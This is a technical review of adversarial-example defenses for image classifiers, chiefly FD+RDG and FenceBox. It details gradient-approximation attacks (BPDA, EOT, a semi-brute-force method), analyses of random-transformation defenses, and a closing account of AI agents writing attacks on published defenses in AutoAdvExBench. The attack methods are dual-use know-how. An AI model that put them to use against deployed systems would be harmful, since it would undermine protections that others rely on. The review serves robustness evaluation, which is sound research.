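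The comparison with other defenses has a similar problem. Qiu and co-authors write that FD+RDG beats 11 published defenses, for which they list ACC figures of 0% to 13%. Some of those figures come from outside groups that were trying to break the defense. Athalye and colleagues, for example, got the 9% for PixelDefend with an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, while FD+RDG's own designers got its 58% with a targeted attack on ImageNet. Figures for a single defense can also vary a lot. FD alone keeps 10% under bounded BPDA in the preprint but 39% in *FENCEBOX*.

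### An attack through the distortion alone

Qiu and co-authors devised the most damaging test in these papers themselves, which they call a "semi-brute-force" attack in the preprint. The attacker ignores the compression and uses EOT to build an adversarial image against the distortion and the classifier, then tries the image on the full defense. If FD removes the adversarial change, the attacker runs more rounds and tries again.

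After 50 rounds of the attack, FD+RDG had an accuracy (ACC) of 40% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%. After 10,000 rounds, which took 19 hours and 54 minutes, the preprint reports an ACC of 8% and an ASR of 90%. The attack succeeded faster against FD+Rand, with an ASR of 70% after 50 rounds and 89% at the end. The next table lists how many rounds the attack needed to reach each ASR, including against the versions with repeated FD.

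| Defense | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD+RDG | 14 | 38 | 59 | 207 | 7,424 |
| FD×2+RDG | 31 | 83 | 538 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| FD×3+RDG | 57 | 216 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

The semi-brute-force attack ignores the compression half of the defense, yet it does much better than BPDA+EOT, which is supposed to handle both halves. This is likely because Qiu and co-authors appear to have used the identity in place of the whole preprocessing function in BPDA+EOT, so the gradient is applied to the wrong pixels. The semi-brute-force attack differentiates through the distortion properly, which seems to matter far more than getting the compression right.

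These results may understate how well FD+RDG works. The defense is random, so an image that fools it once may fail the next time, and the preprint doesn't mention retesting successful images. But a lucky draw will seldom produce the one label the attacker picked from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so luck is unlikely to explain why half of the attacks succeeded within 59 rounds.

These results are hard to reconcile with the preprint's abstract, where Qiu and co-authors write that a defender can keep the ASR below 7% "for the strongest attacks", even after dozens of GPU hours. In the introduction they give the same figure for 10,000 rounds of BPDA+EOT. In the evaluation they don't state how many rounds of BPDA+EOT it took to reach the limit, and the only 10,000-round run they describe is the semi-brute-force one, which had an ASR of 90%. The 7% figure holds for one particular attack and is not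 an upper bound on the ASR an attacker can reach.

The first of the preprint's two replies is that the attack takes too much computing time to be practical. But if the 19 hours and 54 minutes cover all 100 images and every round takes equally long, a round lasts about seven seconds. The attack would then reach 50% in seven minutes and 70% in 25. Even the full 10,000 rounds would take only 12 minutes per image on a server with four consumer graphics cards. Athalye and colleagues had argued two years earlier that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations is not meaningful, and that a defense is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

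The second reply is that the attack's success depends on how well the compression step resists it, so stronger compression would make the attack harder or stop it. Doubling FD cut the ASR after 50 rounds from 40% to 17%, and tripling it kept the ASR below 50% for all 10,000 rounds. This is evidence that compression slows the attack, but neither the preprint nor *FENCEBOX* gives the accuracy of these versions on clean images, which heavier compression normally reduces.

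The attack is also weaker than it could be because it skips FD on both the forward and backward passes, so the gradient never reflects what compression does to the image. Athalye and colleagues had found that this kind of shortcut badly weakens an attack. An attacker who ran FD on the forward pass and replaced it only on the backward pass would probably need far fewer rounds, including against repeated FD. None of the three papers reports such a test.

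In *FENCEBOX*, Qiu and colleagues call the same attack a "more sophisticated" adaptive one and concede that it defeats FD+RDG "to some extent". They also say they do not claim that FD+RDG or FD×3+RDG is an ultimate solution.

### What changed in the journal version

The journal paper omits the semi-brute-force attack. The journal received the manuscript in November 2020, six months after the preprint reported the 90%, and *FENCEBOX* still included the attack that December. In an undated draft of the journal paper, *An Effective and Efficient Preprocessing-based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues also omit the attack and report only those that the defense withstood. The 7% claim is gone from the published abstract but remains in the introduction, for 10,000 rounds of BPDA+EOT. Qiu and colleagues name attacks on part of the preprocessing function as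 a future direction, although the preprint already includes one.

The paper instead tests a new adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains a neural network to imitate the whole defense and takes gradients through that network rather than the identity function. The attack succeeded on none of the 100 images. Qiu and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot find a proper approximation this way, because the network's output differs from the defense's by 0.16 on average.

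That number can be checked against another one in the paper. Two outputs of the defense for the same image differ from each other by 0.22 on average. A fixed function can at best learn the average of all possible outputs, and the typical distance from a random output to that average is smaller than the distance between two outputs by a factor of √2:

0.22 / √2 ≈ 0.16

The network therefore seems to have come about as close as any fixed function could. The new attack probably failed because it imitated a random function with a fixed one, which an attacker who uses EOT does not need to do. It also did worse than the plain identity function, which had an ASR of 2%.

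The journal paper also compares different pairs of steps after 50 rounds of BPDA:

| Compression | Distortion | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New quantization table | RDG | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| New quantization table | Random resizing and padding | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| FD | RDG | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| FD | Random resizing and padding | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Qiu and colleagues take this as proof that both of their steps are better than the ones they replace. The new compression step gains seven or eight images, which is some evidence that it is better. RDG gains one or two, too few to show that it differs from random resizing and padding.

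The main results did not change when the compression step did, although they should have if that step makes so much difference. The journal paper gives the same 231 rounds, 57% ACC and 2% ASR for BPDA as the preprint, and the same 58% and 7% for BPDA+EOT. Its table of results for seven distortion limits also matches the preprint's in every cell, including an ACC of 0.05 that looks like a misprint for 0.95. The distortion limit for the main results is 0.15 in the preprint and the journal paper, 0.25 in the draft and 0.33 in *FENCEBOX*, yet all four report 58% ACC and about 7% ASR for BPDA+EOT. Only the BPDA result in *FENCEBOX* differs, with an ACC of 62%. The journal paper does not explain the match, so it is unclear which version of the defense its main figures describe.

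### Tests by other groups

No outside group appears to have published an attack on FD+RDG or on the FenceBox toolkit. The closest independent test, in *Beware the Black-Box*, covers only FD and only black-box attacks. The paper notes that the black-box attacker in FD's original evaluation was "extremely limited" because it could not query the defense. Other researchers have cited RDG, including Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022), who discuss it in *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* among defenses that protect a network without retraining it or using its training data.

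Qiu and co-authors released their code and, in the preprint, invited others to design adaptive attacks against it. No successful attack has been published, but this is weak evidence of robustness because there is no sign that anyone has tried.

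## Does hiding gradients make a model robust?

When an attack fails against a defense that hides gradients, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. After Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 how often weak attacks were the reason, designers began to test their defenses against adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues put the share of new defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020 (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

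They then used existing techniques to lower the accuracy of thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, usually to that of a baseline model. The designers had often tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defense. Qiu and co-authors did much the same when they ran BPDA with the identity function against a defense that moves pixels.

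Tramèr and colleagues ask several things of an evaluation:

- Attack the whole defense, including any preprocessing, and keep the attack as simple as possible.
- Look for the one or two components that the protection depends on, and target those.
- Choose a loss that really does rise as the attack gets closer to success.
- Run enough steps for the attack to settle, and repeat it from different starting points.
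- Try attacks that use no gradients at all.

They also note that papers proposing a defense usually report untargeted attacks, which Qiu and co-authors did not.

One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, hides gradients on purpose. In each layer the network keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the output jumps about, and a gradient is only valid until the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues got around this by averaging the gradient over M = 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step:

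averaged gradient ≈ (1/M) · Σ ∇L(x + δⱼ, y)

The average smooths out the jumps and leaves a usable slope. The designers had claimed 13.1% accuracy for the plain version and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. The new attack cut these to 0% and 0.16%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 47% at the same budget, so here hiding the gradients made the model much less robust. The attack used during training probably couldn't find adversarial examples either, so the model never learned to resist them.

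### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The closest parallel to FD+RDG is the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. BaRT applies randomly chosen operations, some of them non-differentiable, in random order and at random strengths. The operations include JPEG compression, swirling, noise and zooming. Raff and colleagues reported that models defended with BaRT were 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarially trained models.

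Their attack was BPDA with trained stand-ins. For each transformation t with random settings θ, they trained a small neural network s to produce the same output from the same settings:

minimize the average of ‖s(x; θ) − t(x; θ)‖

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and compared this attack with others. The attacks all combined PGD with EOT, used 40 steps and a budget of 16/255, and differed only in how they computed the gradient.

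| Gradient used by the attacker | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88% | 87% |
| Trained stand-ins for most transformations | 52% | 65% |
| Identity function for all | 36% | 41% |
| Exact where possible, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25% | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26% |

The trained stand-ins were the weakest choice in both columns. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. The images were 224 pixels wide, but each output pixel of these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels further. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. And because the chain rule multiplies the gradients together, one inaccurate stand-in can make the whole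 product inaccurate.

The BaRT result bears directly on the journal version of FD+RDG, which Qiu and co-authors judged hard to approximate because their attack through a trained network failed. The same kind of failure occurred with BaRT because of the approximation chosen, even though better gradients were available.

Nobody has reported attacking FD+RDG with the mix of exact and approximate gradients that did best against full BaRT. The BaRT figures give reason to doubt that FD+RDG would keep 58% accuracy against a good attack, but they don't predict how far accuracy would fall, because the budget, the classes and the classifier all differ.

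Exact gradients may not be enough for an attack to expose a weak defense either. Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest random defense they could from differentiable transformations alone, tuning the settings automatically. Its accuracy was 89% on clean images and 71% against ordinary EOT, but only 6% against their improved attack.

They explain the gap by how much the gradient varies from one random draw to the next. For an idealized smooth and convex problem, the attacker's error after T steps is of the order of

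1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures that variation. When σ is large the second term dominates, and the attacker needs four times as many steps to halve the error. The improved attack reduces the variation by averaging the classifier's scores over the draws before computing the loss, and by giving more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections. It also averages over past steps. Without this last part, the attack left an accuracy of 51%.

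Random transformations did help on CIFAR-10. Against the same attack, the tuned defense kept 30% accuracy, compared with 0% for an undefended model and 45% for adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues.

### Randomness and accuracy pull against each other

Many random defenses are much easier to attack than BaRT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) took five defenses that earlier studies had broken with EOT and attacked them again with a single random draw per step. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. The attack on random resizing and padding needed 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 for the original attack. An iterative attack uses a new draw at every step, so it still averages over draws across steps.

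Gao and colleagues also argue that random preprocessing is limited in principle. For the system to stay accurate, the classifier F should give the same answer whatever transformation t the defense draws:

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every draw of t

If this holds exactly, the defense does nothing, because any image that fools F also fools the protected system. The usability property of Qiu and co-authors, f(g(x)) = f(x), is nearly the same condition, but they require it only for clean images. A defense could in theory satisfy it for clean images and violate it for adversarial ones, but the two kinds look almost identical, and a classifier that ignores a random distortion in one will often ignore it in the other.

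Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off for a toy problem. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and the attacker can shift the input by up to ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, their formulas give these results:

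| Stage | Correct without attack | Of those, still correct under attack | Correct in both cases, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Noise added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Classifier adjusted to the noise | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84% | 82% | 69% |

Measured over all inputs, the noise lowers robustness. It appears to raise robustness from 82% to 86% because that figure leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The noise adds to those errors, so the figure excludes many inputs that would have been easy to attack. Once the designers recover the lost accuracy, the apparent gain disappears. Qiu and co-authors avoid this distortion by computing ACC over all 100 images.

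The same thing happened with real images. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images that a reduced BaRT had transformed, its clean accuracy rose above 90% and the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%.

### What preprocessing still offers

Preprocessing is easier to justify on practical grounds. FD+RDG needs no retraining and lowers clean accuracy by about five points. Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more, from 95% to 78% in the Imagenette tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, but the trained model was still 37% accurate under attack, compared with 6% for the tuned random defense.

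Randomness does slow attackers down. Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand steps before their attack leveled off, whereas ten steps of PGD come close to the best result on an ordinary model. This is a small obstacle for someone preparing a single image in advance, but it matters more to an attacker who can only query a system a limited number of times. Gao and colleagues agree that random preprocessing helps in that case, though an attacker may be able to work out the transformations from the system's answers and then simulate them. In a blog post about their study, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), they write that they found no evidence that such defenses work against white-box attackers.

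*Beware the Black-Box* tests a more capable outsider, who uses the defended system to label training images, trains an imitation on those labels, and attacks the imitation. On each of its two datasets, seven of the nine defenses raised accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over no defense. FD did worse than no defense on small grayscale images of clothing. On CIFAR-10, it gained 13.8 points against an attacker with the full training set, but otherwise made little difference or did slightly worse. A defense using random resizing and padding gained little on either dataset.

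BaRT did better on the clothing pictures, gaining more than 25 points, but one version lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. On CIFAR-10, its heaviest version reduced clean accuracy to about 48%. The pictures in both datasets are only 28 or 32 pixels wide, so a distortion that hardly affects an ImageNet photograph can ruin them. The study also left out attacks that rely on queries alone, partly because a little randomness often stops them. The results are therefore evidence against using FD alone, but FD+RDG might still be useful against an attacker limited to queries.

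Some designers present preprocessing as one layer of defense among several. *Shield* (2018), which introduced the SHIELD compression defense, says it is not a panacea and recommends combining it with other techniques. Layering works well when an attack that gets through one layer is likely to fail at the next. But a white-box attacker can attack the whole stack as a single function. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports adaptive attacks on ensembles of input transformations and concludes that these ensembles do not provide the expected robustness.

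Combining defenses can also make a model less robust. When Sitawarin and colleagues combined their random transformations with adversarial training, the model kept 9% accuracy under attack on Imagenette, compared with 37% for adversarial training alone. The attack they used in training was too weak to find good adversarial examples through the randomness. Adding a preprocessor after adversarial training could avoid that problem, but the preprocessor can itself be vulnerable, at least when it is a neural network. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) describes how an attacker can make such a network produce an image with more harmful noise than its input.

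### Randomness with a proof

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, often a thousand or more, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The protection comes from this vote rather than from hiding the gradient, which an attacker can still compute easily.

Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the votes can't change much. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After a change of size ‖δ‖, the probability of the winning label is at least

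Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

As long as this stays above one half, the label cannot change. It does so for every change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where R is a Euclidean distance over the whole image. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a small, known chance of error. It holds against any attack within R, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The guaranteed distance is short, though. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. This equals a root-mean-square change of 0.0012 across a 299 × 299 color image, or about a third of a brightness level. Qiu and co-authors allow their BPDA attacker about 40 times as much. The proof does not apply to FD+RDG, because random stretching moves the pixels instead of adding Gaussian noise to their values.

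### Newer defenses and automated attacks

Researchers have kept proposing random and layered defenses. "Ensemble everything everywhere", from 2024, gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's inner layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Jie Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) confirmed that the defense kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, the attack its designers had used to test it.

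They then tested whether that attack could reliably find adversarial examples. They modified the classifier so that every image was certain to have one nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found them only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defense were weak evidence of robustness.

A plain PGD attack with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54%. Zhang and colleagues then computed the attack on a version of the model that averaged its layers' predictions, which lowered the real model's accuracy to 33%. EOT lowered it to 28%. More steps, more random draws and a different loss lowered it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%.

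Attackers also make mistakes, and the first version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. Jie Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

Diffusion purification is harder to assess. The defense adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove it step by step. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares such purifiers with blurring and JPEG compression, and finds that BPDA with the identity function is much less effective against the purifiers because they substantially change even clean images. This supports the preprint's idea that a large distance between g(x) and x weakens that form of BPDA. An attacker with enough memory and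 computing time can use the true gradients instead. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, notes that several studies have found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defenses because of obfuscated gradients, and that researchers now compute gradients through the entire diffusion process.

In a small experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025), running 100 steps of PGD with EOT on 64 images against a weakened diffusion defense took two days on two data-center GPUs and reduced the defense's estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. The defense sometimes mislabels images it otherwise labels correctly, which makes its results hard to compare with those of other defenses. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that later studies found the original robustness figures too high, and that researchers still disagree about how evaluations should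 treat randomness.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues argue that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, and that the shift to language models has made matters worse.

Automated testing could make it easier to check old defenses. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of published defenses and asked them to write attacks. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its value on clean inputs. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the 24 defenses that researchers had rewritten as exercises and 37% of the 51 in their original code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, working alone, broke 79% and 30%. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably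 understate what agents can do now.

Obfuscated gradients were one of the main obstacles for agents attacking the defenses in the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*. The agent that did best on the original code got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and completed a working iterative attack on 11. When the gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, it never found a fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for TensorFlow 1, because the agents kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1 lacks. The published FenceBox experiments also used TensorFlow 1, so an agent could fail against FenceBox for reasons unrelated to robustness.
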